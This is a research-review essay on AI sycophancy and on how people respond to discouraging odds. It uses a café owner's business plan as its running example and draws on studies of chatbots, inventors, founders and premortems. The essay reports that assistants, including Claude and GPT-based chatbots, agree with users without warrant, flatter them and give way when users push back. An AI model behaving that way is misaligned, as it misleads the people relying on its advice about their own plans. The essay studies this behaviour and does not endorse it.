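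Anthropic reports much lower rates for Claude, partly because it counted only unwarranted agreement, not every endorsement. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The company describes these two topics as exceptions but doesn't state rates for careers or money in the text. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so all topics other than relationships must have averaged about 7%.

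The company links the high rate for relationships partly to the pushback effect described earlier, since users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with about 15% of others. In the café owner's case, the assistant's reply to an objection such as "But you haven't seen the location" may therefore be more of a concern than its first answer.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pressure. To test them, it took real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic and had the new model continue from partway through, as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. The company couldn't say how much the new training had contributed, because other things had also changed between the two models. It also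 used Claude to grade the replies.

### Examples that only confirm

Even a truthful assistant can mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well but doesn't know how the assistant chose the examples.

The odds formula from earlier shows how asking only for success stories can make an owner too confident. Suppose the owner gives the café a 30% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 7, and asks for examples of small cafés that did well. The assistant finds three. If the owner treats each example as twice as likely to turn up when their own café will succeed as when it will fail, the odds double three times to 24 to 7, and the chance rises to 77%. But the assistant would have found three successful cafés whatever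 this one's prospects, so each example should multiply the odds by 1, which leaves the chance at 30%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind it. In each of three rounds, they typed a guess into a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "goes up by 2" would learn nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both the guess and the rule, but could rule out that guess after seeing 2, 8, 14.

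Among people using the default chatbot, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot had instructions to confirm each guess, 8.4% found it and average confidence rose by 9.5 points. The difference between these two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Among people given random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

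The random sequences worked somewhat like a reference class, because nobody had picked them to suit the person's guess. A café owner would get something similar from the results of the last 20 cafés to open nearby, including those that closed. But evidence against a bad guess doesn't necessarily lead people to a better one. Seven in ten people who saw the random sequences still didn't find the rule, and many of them ended up much less sure of anything.

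### Biased advice that still helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a study of about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as how much money to give a stranger. For each of ten decisions, participants read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

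The chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that this would move people who leaned in opposite directions further apart.

Without the chatbot, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation measures how much people's choices normally vary. The conversations narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The groups moved apart by more than a negligible amount in only one of the 30 tasks, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result could easily be chance.

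People's views can converge without becoming more accurate. If one person leans towards signing a café lease and another leans against it, and both end up less sure, at least one of them may have been talked out of the right decision. The better evidence that the advice helped comes from the tasks with correct answers, where three minutes of conversation with the chatbot produced a small but real gain in accuracy of 0.12 standard deviations.

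Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to side with them and adjust for it, while still learning from the facts it mentions. Several findings fit this explanation. Opinions converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments, and among people who used AI at least weekly. These are correlations, but the researchers also varied the sycophancy directly. When they instructed the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning, and the groups ended up about as far apart as if they had never talked to it.

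### Why the two results differ

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that made decisions without a chatbot. But everyone in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle used one, so they could show that the default chatbot did worse than random examples, but not that it did worse than no chatbot.

The chatbots also gave different kinds of help. In the puzzle, the chatbot could supply only another sequence, and people learned almost nothing from one that fitted their guess. In the decision study, more than a third of the considerations still went against the person's leaning, and the chatbot could do sums and explain the problem. An assistant that lists successful cafés is like the puzzle chatbot. The chatbot in the decision study is more like an assistant that agrees six months is exciting, then points out that the café would need 100 customers a day.

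Neither experiment tested a real venture. The number puzzle took about five minutes and paid $1.10. In the decision task closest to running a café, participants chose how much stock to produce without knowing demand, and they had formed their initial leaning minutes earlier. A café owner may have had the plan for two years and told everyone they know. People probably find it easier to revise a first impression of someone else's problem than to give up a plan of their own.

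Cheng and colleagues made the stakes more personal by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model then rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a disapproving one, and they were less willing to make amends. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model changing people's minds. Also, in a quarrel the model hasn't heard the other person's side, whereas with a café plan it mostly lacks facts about customers and costs.

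### AI advice in working businesses

Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which outside evaluators gave higher ratings to business ideas people had developed with AI than to ideas people had developed alone. But the evaluators judged the ideas on paper, so their ratings don't show whether the ideas would make money.

In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4 model, and gave others a standard business guide. On average, the AI adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, while those whose businesses were struggling did worse.

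These owners already had businesses, and the experiment didn't test whether giving them odds would help. It does suggest that the same assistant can help one owner and harm another. A first-time café owner can't yet tell which of ten plausible suggestions would suit the café, so an average gain across all users would be weak evidence that this owner is better off.

### Accuracy and approval

If users gave better ratings to more accurate assistants, developers would have a commercial reason to make assistants frank about users' plans. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees.

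All four versions scored 53% to 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

The default version also gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they really liked it. This happened in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, where 50% would mean no effect, compared with 65% for the accuracy-first version. An owner who introduces a business plan with "I'm really happy with this" could therefore expect more positive comments than the same plan would otherwise get.

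People nevertheless liked the accuracy-first version least. After discussing policy questions such as a four-day working week, participants gave it 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for the default, and rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default. In a separate task, people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the final emails were about equally good with each.

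These ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval on another, and policy questions often have no correct answer. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed in a colder tone. If tone caused the low ratings, a developer could raise them without making the assistant less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which. They tried to keep tone the same by giving all three assistants identical style instructions. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33% in an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and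 was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

In a related experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by a sycophantic assistant than by a neutral one but rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. Over three weeks of regular conversations, people with the sycophantic assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. A café owner who feels understood could therefore be more likely to act on a poor forecast.

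People seem to want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated their extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including some current in September 2026. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown since 2024. Developers may already have settled near the level of agreement that users like.

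Companies have little commercial reason to make assistants more flattering, but also little to make them less so. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic model more than the disapproving one and were 13% more willing to return to it, and they warn that training on immediate satisfaction will favour agreement. Stanford University reports that the team could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". Reducing agreement may therefore be technically easy, even if a company loses some goodwill by doing so.

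None of these studies measured how people rate an assistant that gives them accurate odds on their own plan. People also gave their ratings during the studies or soon after the conversations, long before a café owner could tell whether a forecast of 14 months was better than one of 6.

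## What people do after hearing discouraging odds, and whether hope helps

Researchers have followed up on some people who received bad news about their plans from human experts. The best evidence comes from Canadian inventors, who had paid for an opinion, and American startup founders, some of whom were told, without asking, how judges had ranked them.

### Inventors whose advisers said stop

From 1976, the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, ran an Inventor's Assistance Program that assessed inventions before they went on sale. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes how it worked. The inventor paid about US$185 (in 1995) and filled in a questionnaire. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on the idea, compared it with a few similar ones in the program's files and scored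 it on 37 criteria, such as likely profit and technical risk. The analysts then met and agreed on an overall grade from A to E. By this stage, the average inventor had already spent about C$6,600.

The table shows what happened to 559 inventions that the program graded between 1989 and 1993.

| Grade and advice | Share of inventions | Reached the market | Median return for those that did |
|---|---|---|---|
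| A: develop it | 5% | 71% | +26% (A and B together) |
| B: may go ahead, but collect more data | 7% | 24% | see A |
| C: go ahead, but expect modest returns | 15% | 20% | −13% |
| D: doubtful, don't develop it further | 61% | 4% | −28.5% |
| E: stop | 12% | 1% | not applicable |

"Reached the market" means only that the inventor sold something. Of the 411 inventions graded D or E, 15 reached the market, compared with 45 of the other 148.

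Thomas Åstebro and two colleagues report in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* that 29% of inventors kept spending money and 51% kept spending time after being advised to stop. Marsden (2016), in *Ideas Aren't Everything*, puts the number of inventors surveyed at 780. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the bad news, but inventors' confidence in their own judgment made no difference.

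These figures don't show how well the advice worked, because the survey had no comparison group of inventors who received no advice. Some of the 71% who stopped spending money might have stopped because they ran out. Continuing to spend time also defies the advice only mildly, since an evening's work on an invention costs little money.

Inventors who had already spent more also tended to spend more after being told to stop. Someone who had spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. The researchers see this as sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue because of money one can't get back. But this is a correlation, and inventors who had spent more may have had more money or more expensive inventions. Adomdza's related thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the advice. If the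 same is true of people planning cafés, an assistant should mention the odds before they have spent six months on the plan.

### Were they wrong to continue?

Just under 4% of the inventions graded D or E reached the market, but that figure counts as failures the inventions whose inventors gave up. About half of the inventors in the survey kept working. If the same share did so here, and only their inventions could reach the market, the rate among them was roughly 7%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different groups of inventors. A 7% chance is still poor, and most of the D-rated inventions that reached the market lost money.

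The program's advice could also have caused some of the failures it predicted, by discouraging inventors whose ideas were sound. Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis that tried to separate the effect of the advice from the quality of the ideas. It found that quality explained most of what inventors did, and that the advice had only a small effect on their chances of success. This suggests that the grades caused few of the failures they predicted, and that some of the inventors who stopped after bad news would have stopped anyway.

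Inventors might also have continued for a small chance at a very large gain. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Åstebro estimated that an investor who backed all 1,091 inventions in a sample from the program would have earned an average of 11.4% a year, more than from a safe investment but less than from early-stage venture capital. Only 75 of the inventions reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%.

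An investor could have backed all the inventions, but each inventor usually had only one. An inventor who kept going after an E may have understood the odds and still wanted the gamble. In a laboratory experiment, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Skewness Seeking*, found that both students and experienced executives took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of an unusually large prize.

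### Good rankings, poor probabilities

The program's analysts could tell strong inventions from weak ones, but their grades implied chances of success that were too high. The analysts didn't state probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler inferred them from a statistical model of the grades. The researchers attribute the overestimates to the analysts' focus on the details of each case. The program had thousands of past reviews, but the analysts used them to find a few similar inventions rather than to count how many had succeeded.

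Before the program received figures on success rates in 1997, its senior analyst expected fewer than 10% of inventions to succeed, close to the 11% rate in the sample. Like Seymour Fox on Kahneman's textbook committee, the analyst knew roughly what the base rate was, but it apparently had too little influence on the judgments of individual cases.

The base rate would have been a poor substitute for the grades, though. If A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right about 79% of the inventions. Telling all 559 inventors that they would fail would have been right 89% of the time, but it would have missed all 60 successes. An assistant that gives every café owner the same figure likewise can't identify the plans that are more likely to succeed. It would do better to judge how each plan compares with others, then check how often similarly rated plans have succeeded. Even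 among inventions with an encouraging grade of B, only about a quarter reached the market.

The inventors also needed a base rate from inventors like themselves. Åstebro and Michela, in *Predictors of the Survival of Innovations*, found that 50 of 561 inventions from the program, or about 9%, had gone on sale. They contrast this with a rate of about 25% for new ideas at companies belonging to a product-development association. An independent inventor who used the companies' rate would start with an estimate nearly three times too high.

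### Founders who learned their rank

The inventors had asked for a verdict, but the café owner hasn't. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) studied founders whose position was closer to the café owner's. They had entered startup competitions hoping to win money and meet investors. Some of the competitions sent them their ranking afterwards but hadn't advertised this, so founders couldn't have entered to get it.

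A draft of Howell's paper covers 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions. In 53 competitions, founders learned only whether they had won or lost. In the other 34, they also privately learned their rank. Howell looked at the losers and counted a venture as continuing if it had at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016.

Lower-ranked losers are more likely to give up even if nobody tells them their rank, because their ventures are weaker. Howell therefore compared the survival gap between higher- and lower-ranked losers across the two kinds of competition. The gap was 8.6 percentage points wider where founders knew their rank. Since about 66% of ventures closed overall, Howell describes this as a 13% increase in abandonment. Most of the effect appeared within six months.

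The ventures weren't randomly assigned to competitions, so other differences between the competitions could have contributed to the gap. The Cleantech Open allows a comparison within a single competition, because it sent out rankings in 2011 but in no other year Howell studied. The gap was 11 to 13 points wider that year.

The 13% figure reflects encouragement as well as discouragement, and the estimates can't fully separate the two. In Howell's main estimates, lower-ranked losers who knew their rank were only about 2 points less likely to continue than those who didn't, while higher-ranked losers who knew theirs were nearly 7 points more likely to continue. Some of that difference arises because the competitions that sent rankings attracted more mature ventures, but Howell also concludes that learning they had nearly won encouraged founders to keep going.

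A rank gives some people good news, but a single base rate can't identify the founders with excellent plans. An assistant that says only "most cafés miss this target" gives every owner discouraging news, including those whose plans are excellent.

Founders responded much more strongly to a ranking when more judges had contributed to it, and more to low marks for their finances, market or team than to low marks for their presentation. The estimated effect was 18 points among women and 7 among men, but the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, advisors that volunteer bad odds by default would discourage women more than men with equally good plans.

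### Did the right ventures stop?

The rankings contained some information about quality. A venture ranked a tenth of the list higher was about 1.8 percentage points more likely to get outside funding later, compared with an average chance of 24%. A very low rank is therefore worth considering, but it isn't enough to identify which ventures will fail.

Howell looked for signs that feedback had led promising companies to shut down. Among lower-ranked losers, 2.1% of those that knew their rank were later acquired, compared with 3.2% of those that didn't. The acquisitions all appeared to be minor, and no company in either group went public. Founders who gave up after bad feedback were also no less likely to hold a senior job later.

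These results suggest that the feedback did little harm, but they don't show that founders were better off for stopping. Howell had no data on their earnings. A business that would have given its founder a modest living for 20 years wouldn't count as a major success in this comparison, even though the founder might have been very happy with it. The sample also excludes local businesses such as restaurants, whose owners usually aim for a modest living.

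### When a coin makes the decision

Most of this evidence concerns people who persist too long. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, looked for the opposite mistake. People struggling with a decision visited his website, chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", and tossed a virtual coin. They were told, depending on the toss, to make the change or leave things as they were. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. Over about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 893 about starting a business.

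People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a scale of 1 to 10, than people who didn't. This is only a correlation. People who left their jobs, for example, may have had better offers waiting, or may have been people who cheer up quickly.

The coin allowed Levitt to test for cause and effect, because it divided people at random. For important decisions, the coin's telling people to change made them about 11 percentage points more likely to do it. Any difference in later happiness between the two groups should therefore come from the people whose minds the coin changed:

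effect of changing = difference in average happiness ÷ difference in share who changed

At six months, Levitt's estimate for important decisions was 2.15 points, which is the difference of about 0.24 points between everyone whose coin toss came up "change" and everyone whose toss came up "don't change", divided by 0.112. At two months, the estimate was about half a point and could have been due to chance. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes. In the published version (2021), people whose toss came up "change" were also more satisfied with their decisions.

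The calculation assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. The result would be wrong if, for example, people felt bad about disobeying the coin. Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error, and this is a serious problem for the individual questions. For quitting a job, the estimate was 5.2 points, with a 95% range from about 0.7 to 9.7. For starting a business, the range was about −6 to +16, on a scale where nobody can move more than 9 points. The study therefore provides almost no information about whether starting a business makes people happier.

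Levitt's volunteers were also unusual. Many came through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, which Levitt helped create, and all were willing to consider settling a major decision with a coin toss. More importantly, they were undecided. The result may apply to someone who has put off opening a café for five years and can't say why, but the owner in this example has already decided. An assistant that treated both people as too cautious would give the owner encouragement they don't need.

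Many people also stopped answering. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months but 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. He checked who was missing using reports from friends, whom about 30% of participants had named. People who had made a change and were happy about it were especially likely to reply, and he estimated that this inflated the simple six-month correlation between change and happiness by about 20%. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after one result of the coin than the other, so the causal estimate seems less affected, though the check covers only people with a friend who responded.

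Six months is also early to judge a business. Someone who quit a miserable job in January to open a café may feel wonderful in July, while they still have savings to spend.

Before the toss, the website showed each user a randomly chosen fact about their decision. People thinking of quitting their jobs saw either that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009 or that people who dislike their jobs report lower wellbeing than the unemployed. Which fact they saw made no detectable difference to what they did. This is some reason to doubt that a single statistic on a screen will change a major decision, although both facts favoured quitting, so the comparison didn't test the effect of discouraging odds.

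### Does optimism improve performance?

An accurate forecast could lower owners' chances of success if it made them work less hard. Marušić and James defended confidence partly because some actions depend on it. Psychologists have tested how much confidence helps by making some people more optimistic than others and comparing their results.

Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore published a series of such experiments in 2015. They led some participants to expect to do well at a task and others to expect to do badly. In one task, participants searched for the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The optimists searched longer, but optimism improved performance much less than other participants had predicted. People seem to overestimate how much optimism helps, probably because they notice the extra effort and assume it leads to success.

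Persistence is valuable when more effort reliably produces more results, but less so when someone is looking in the wrong place. An optimistic café owner might hand out leaflets for three more weekends, which helps only if the street has enough potential customers.

People's predictions of when they will finish a task can also affect when they do finish. In experiments published in 2010, Roger Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Dale Griffin prompted people to predict earlier or later completion dates. An earlier prediction led people to finish sooner when they could do the task in a single session. For projects with several steps, it affected the early stages more than the finishing date, because there was more time for interruptions and other commitments to delay the work.

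On this evidence, an ambitious date might get the café owner to call the builder on Monday instead of the following week. It probably won't help the café break even months sooner, because that depends on many steps and many other people. An assistant can keep most of the benefit by setting early targets for individual tasks, such as getting three quotes by Friday, and using a more realistic date for the budget.

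### Fantasies and obstacles

Hope can mean believing that something is likely, which the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen calls an expectation, or enjoying the thought of it, which she calls a positive fantasy. An owner might give the café a 70% chance of success, or spend the bus ride home picturing a queue out of the door. The two often go together, but Oettingen found that they predict different results.

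In a 1991 study with Thomas Wadden, Gabriele Oettingen followed 25 women in a weight-loss program. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight over the next year, while those with the most positive fantasies about being slim lost less. In a later study with Doris Mayer, graduates who expected to find a good job did better than those who often fantasized about finding one, who sent out fewer applications and had received fewer offers two years later.

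These findings are correlations, and the one about expectations is especially hard to interpret. A graduate with excellent grades has good reason to expect a job, so the grades could explain both the expectation and the offers. In that case, talking a weaker graduate into the same expectation wouldn't lead to the same offers.

In a 2011 experiment, Heather Kappes and Oettingen asked some participants to imagine an ideal version of the coming week and others to think about it more neutrally. Those who imagined the ideal week felt less energetic and got less done. Kappes and Oettingen suggest that a vivid fantasy gives people some of the pleasure of success in advance, so they feel less need to work for it. A student's week is very different from opening a café, but the result is a reason for an assistant not to fill a business plan with descriptions of a packed room and glowing reviews.

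Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting. The person imagines the result they want, and then the main obstacle in themselves or their situation. A café owner might picture a busy Saturday, and then a quiet Tuesday when they'd be tempted to close early. The order matters because the person has to see the obstacle as standing between them and the goal.

In experiments by Oettingen and her colleagues, people who used mental contrasting (imagining success, then the obstacles to it) became more committed to a goal if they thought they were likely to succeed, and tended to let it go if they thought success unlikely. Among people who only fantasized or only thought about obstacles, commitment depended much less on how likely they thought success was.

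How useful the exercise is therefore depends on how accurate the person's expectations are. Suppose the owner believes there is an 80% chance of breaking even in six months when the true chance is 30%. Mental contrasting could strengthen their commitment to a plan they would drop if they knew the odds. If the assistant gives the base rate first, the exercise may help the owner decide whether to pursue the plan, change it or drop it.

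Researchers often combine mental contrasting with if-then plans, such as "If fewer than 20 people come in before noon, I'll take samples to the office next door." A 2021 meta-analysis by Guoxia Wang and colleagues found that the combination improved goal attainment by about a third of a standard deviation on average. That is a useful gain from a short exercise, but most of the goals were in areas like studying and health, where people have more control over the result than a café owner has over demand.

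### Optimistic founders

The evidence from real businesses is correlational, because researchers can't easily make some founders optimistic for ten years and others pessimistic. It mostly links optimism to worse results. In 2009, Keith Hmieleski and Robert Baron reported that the new ventures of more optimistic American entrepreneurs grew less in revenue and employment. The link was stronger among founders who had started businesses before, and in industries that were changing quickly.

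Comparisons of founders can mislead because success can affect optimism. David de Meza and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2019 study of British survey data by measuring optimism while people still worked for someone else. They measured it by comparing people's financial forecasts with what then happened. Among those who later ran a business, people with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism.

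This may be because optimism leads people to start worse businesses, rather than because it makes them worse at running one. Suppose two people each earn $60,000 in a job and will leave only for a business they expect to pay more. One forecasts accurately, while the other overestimates income by 30%. The accurate forecaster turns down any business that would pay less than $60,000, but the optimist accepts any that would actually pay more than about $46,000. The optimist's businesses will pay less on average, even if both people run them equally well.

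If this explains most of the gap, the damage happens when people decide whether to start, so an accurate forecast is most valuable before the owner signs the lease. Optimism could also hurt people's choice of business but help them a little once they are running it, since the experiments found that optimists persist for longer. None of the studies of founders can separate these two effects cleanly.

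These earnings figures, like Hamilton's, leave out the other rewards of self-employment. That is a better argument for telling optimists the expected income than for hiding it, because someone who would accept $46,000 to run a café can still choose to do so when they know the figure.

### The hiding hand

Hirschman made the most ambitious case for not knowing the odds. He argued that underestimating difficulties can lead people into worthwhile projects. In the 1960s he visited development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill at Karnaphuli in what is now Bangladesh. The mill relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every few decades, and new shoots would take years to grow. The mill's operators organized bamboo collection from villages across the region and began testing other fast-growing plants. In Hirschman's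 view, they ended up with a more varied supply than they had planned.

If the planners had known about the problem with the bamboo supply, they might never have built the mill. Hirschman called this the "hiding hand", because planners don't see the problems until they have committed themselves and have to find creative solutions.

For the café, this would mean that an owner who didn't know about the slow first winter would open, face empty tables and discover a profitable trade in office catering. An owner who knew would keep their job and never open, so an assistant that volunteered the 18-month average would prevent the discovery.

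The mill was completed, and a visitor to completed projects sees few of those that ran into trouble and disappeared. In the test described earlier, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein instead looked at a sample of 2,062 large projects. They counted a project in Hirschman's favour if its unexpected benefits outweighed its unexpected costs. In the other 78%, they saw a "malevolent" hiding hand, which they considered another form of the planning fallacy.

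Their test is stricter about value for money than it might appear. Suppose a project is forecast to cost $100 million and produce $200 million in benefits, but it actually costs $150 million and produces $240 million. Costs exceeded the forecast by 50% and benefits by only 20%, so a comparison of percentages counts the project against Hirschman. Yet it still produced $90 million more than it cost, and people may have solved some difficult problems along the way.

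Critics made broader objections in the journal *World Development* in 2018. Lavagnon Ika called the test a straw man, arguing that it reduced Hirschman's idea to a comparison of costs and benefits and left out much of what he meant by a project's success. Philipp Lepenies argued that the statistical test missed Hirschman's purpose, which was to help people notice possibilities in particular projects rather than to state a law about the average project. Flyvbjerg replied in the same journal that the planning fallacy explained the evidence better.

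The critics are right that a comparison of costs and benefits can't detect creativity. A project may exceed its forecast because demand rose, or fall short of it despite brilliant improvisation. But their defence weakens the case for using the hiding hand as a reason to keep people ignorant. If the hiding hand is a possibility rather than a tendency, an advisor can't know in advance whether ignorance will help this owner.

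The argument also assumes that people can't abandon the project when trouble arrives and that they have the resources to fix it. A large paper mill has government backing and too much machinery to leave idle. The café in the example has $20,000 left after opening. An owner who knows about the slow winter can try selling lunches to nearby offices before signing the lease, while one who finds out in month five has about a month of savings left to come up with that idea.

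## Premortems and rules for when to give the odds

The psychologist Gary Klein devised an exercise called a premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. A café owner can use it to identify a risk such as a slow winter in advance. The exercise produces possible causes of failure rather than odds, so a hopeful owner may find it easier to accept than a failure rate.

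### Imagining that the café has closed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the exercise for a team that has just heard a plan:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
3. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
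4. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

People in planning meetings often discuss what might go wrong. In a premortem, Klein has them assume the plan has already failed and explain why, because he thinks people with doubts keep quiet while a plan is taking shape. In one of his examples, a team was preparing software for military planners, and a man who had said nothing during a long opening meeting pointed out in the premortem that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it and the project succeeded, although someone might have noticed the problem without a premortem.

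An assistant could run a short version for the café: "It's next March. The café closed last week and the $60,000 is gone. Take five minutes to write down what happened, and I'll add my ideas afterwards." The owner should write first because Klein has people work separately before they share anything. The list might look like this:

| What happened | What the owner could do now |
|---|---|
| The ventilation permit took four months, and I paid rent the whole time | Ask the landlord to start the rent when the permit arrives |
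| The offices nearby were half empty on Mondays and Fridays | Count passers-by on those days too |
| I was ill for two weeks in November and nobody else could open | Train one person to open alone |
| I could see it wasn't working in month four but kept going until month seven | Agree now on the bank balance at which the café closes |

Klein designed the premortem to get colleagues to share doubts they would otherwise keep quiet, and a person working alone has no such colleagues. The owner could ask a spouse or a friend who has run a shop to write a list as well.

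### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supports the method with one piece of research, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People who recommend premortems often repeat this figure.

*The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the research, explains that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess how good the reasons were, so it is a mistake to say that people "correctly" identified more of them. A café owner who would have listed ten causes of failure might list thirteen. The extra three could include the permit delay that would have closed the café, or they could all restate that business was slow.

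A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which *The premortem* also describes, did measure the quality of the risks people identified. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams listed more risks that were both original and plausible. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting the serious problems that the original planners had missed.

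This is better support for premortems than the 30% figure, though it comes from engineers assessing someone else's plan in a field they knew well. A first-time café owner knows less, and imagining failure can't reveal a licensing rule they have never heard of.

There is very little evidence on whether premortems improve results. In one set of timed field exercises with only 52 army cadets, teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls than teams that used the standard military planning process, and took no longer to plan.

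### Confidence falls and then recovers

Most experiments have measured confidence instead. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of several methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

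Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, and nobody carried out the lockdown to test whether they were. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret. A café owner has reason to regain some confidence after negotiating a later start to the rent, but not after just writing "do more marketing" next to "not enough customers."

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed 53 students a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, while others imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues expected groups to lose more confidence than people working alone, but found no clear difference. That is mildly encouraging for an owner who has only an assistant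 to work with, although a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

Premortems may also change what people blame for failure. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

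Bad luck is a fair explanation for a wrong basketball prediction, but a café owner who lists only a recession, roadworks and a wet summer as causes of failure has nothing to act on. An assistant could ask for at least two causes that the owner could have prevented, and what the owner will do about each one and by what date.

### When the assistant writes the list

In a few seconds, an assistant can list twenty reasons for a café's failure. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's. Such a comparison can show how the lists differ, but finding out which list contains the causes that matter requires real projects.

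A model may be poor at picking out the important items, even by its own standards. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts of an event would disagree. They then had the models forecast the event many times and checked where the forecasts disagreed. Before one college basketball game, one model's list included whether free throws would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over such things as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the questions named in advance matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have.

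This shows that models are bad at predicting their own reasoning, not that they misjudge why projects fail. If every forecast includes an airline's cash shortage, the shortage won't be among the differences between forecasts, but it may still determine whether the airline goes bankrupt. The finding is a reason not to assume that the first three risks on an AI-written list for the café are the three biggest.

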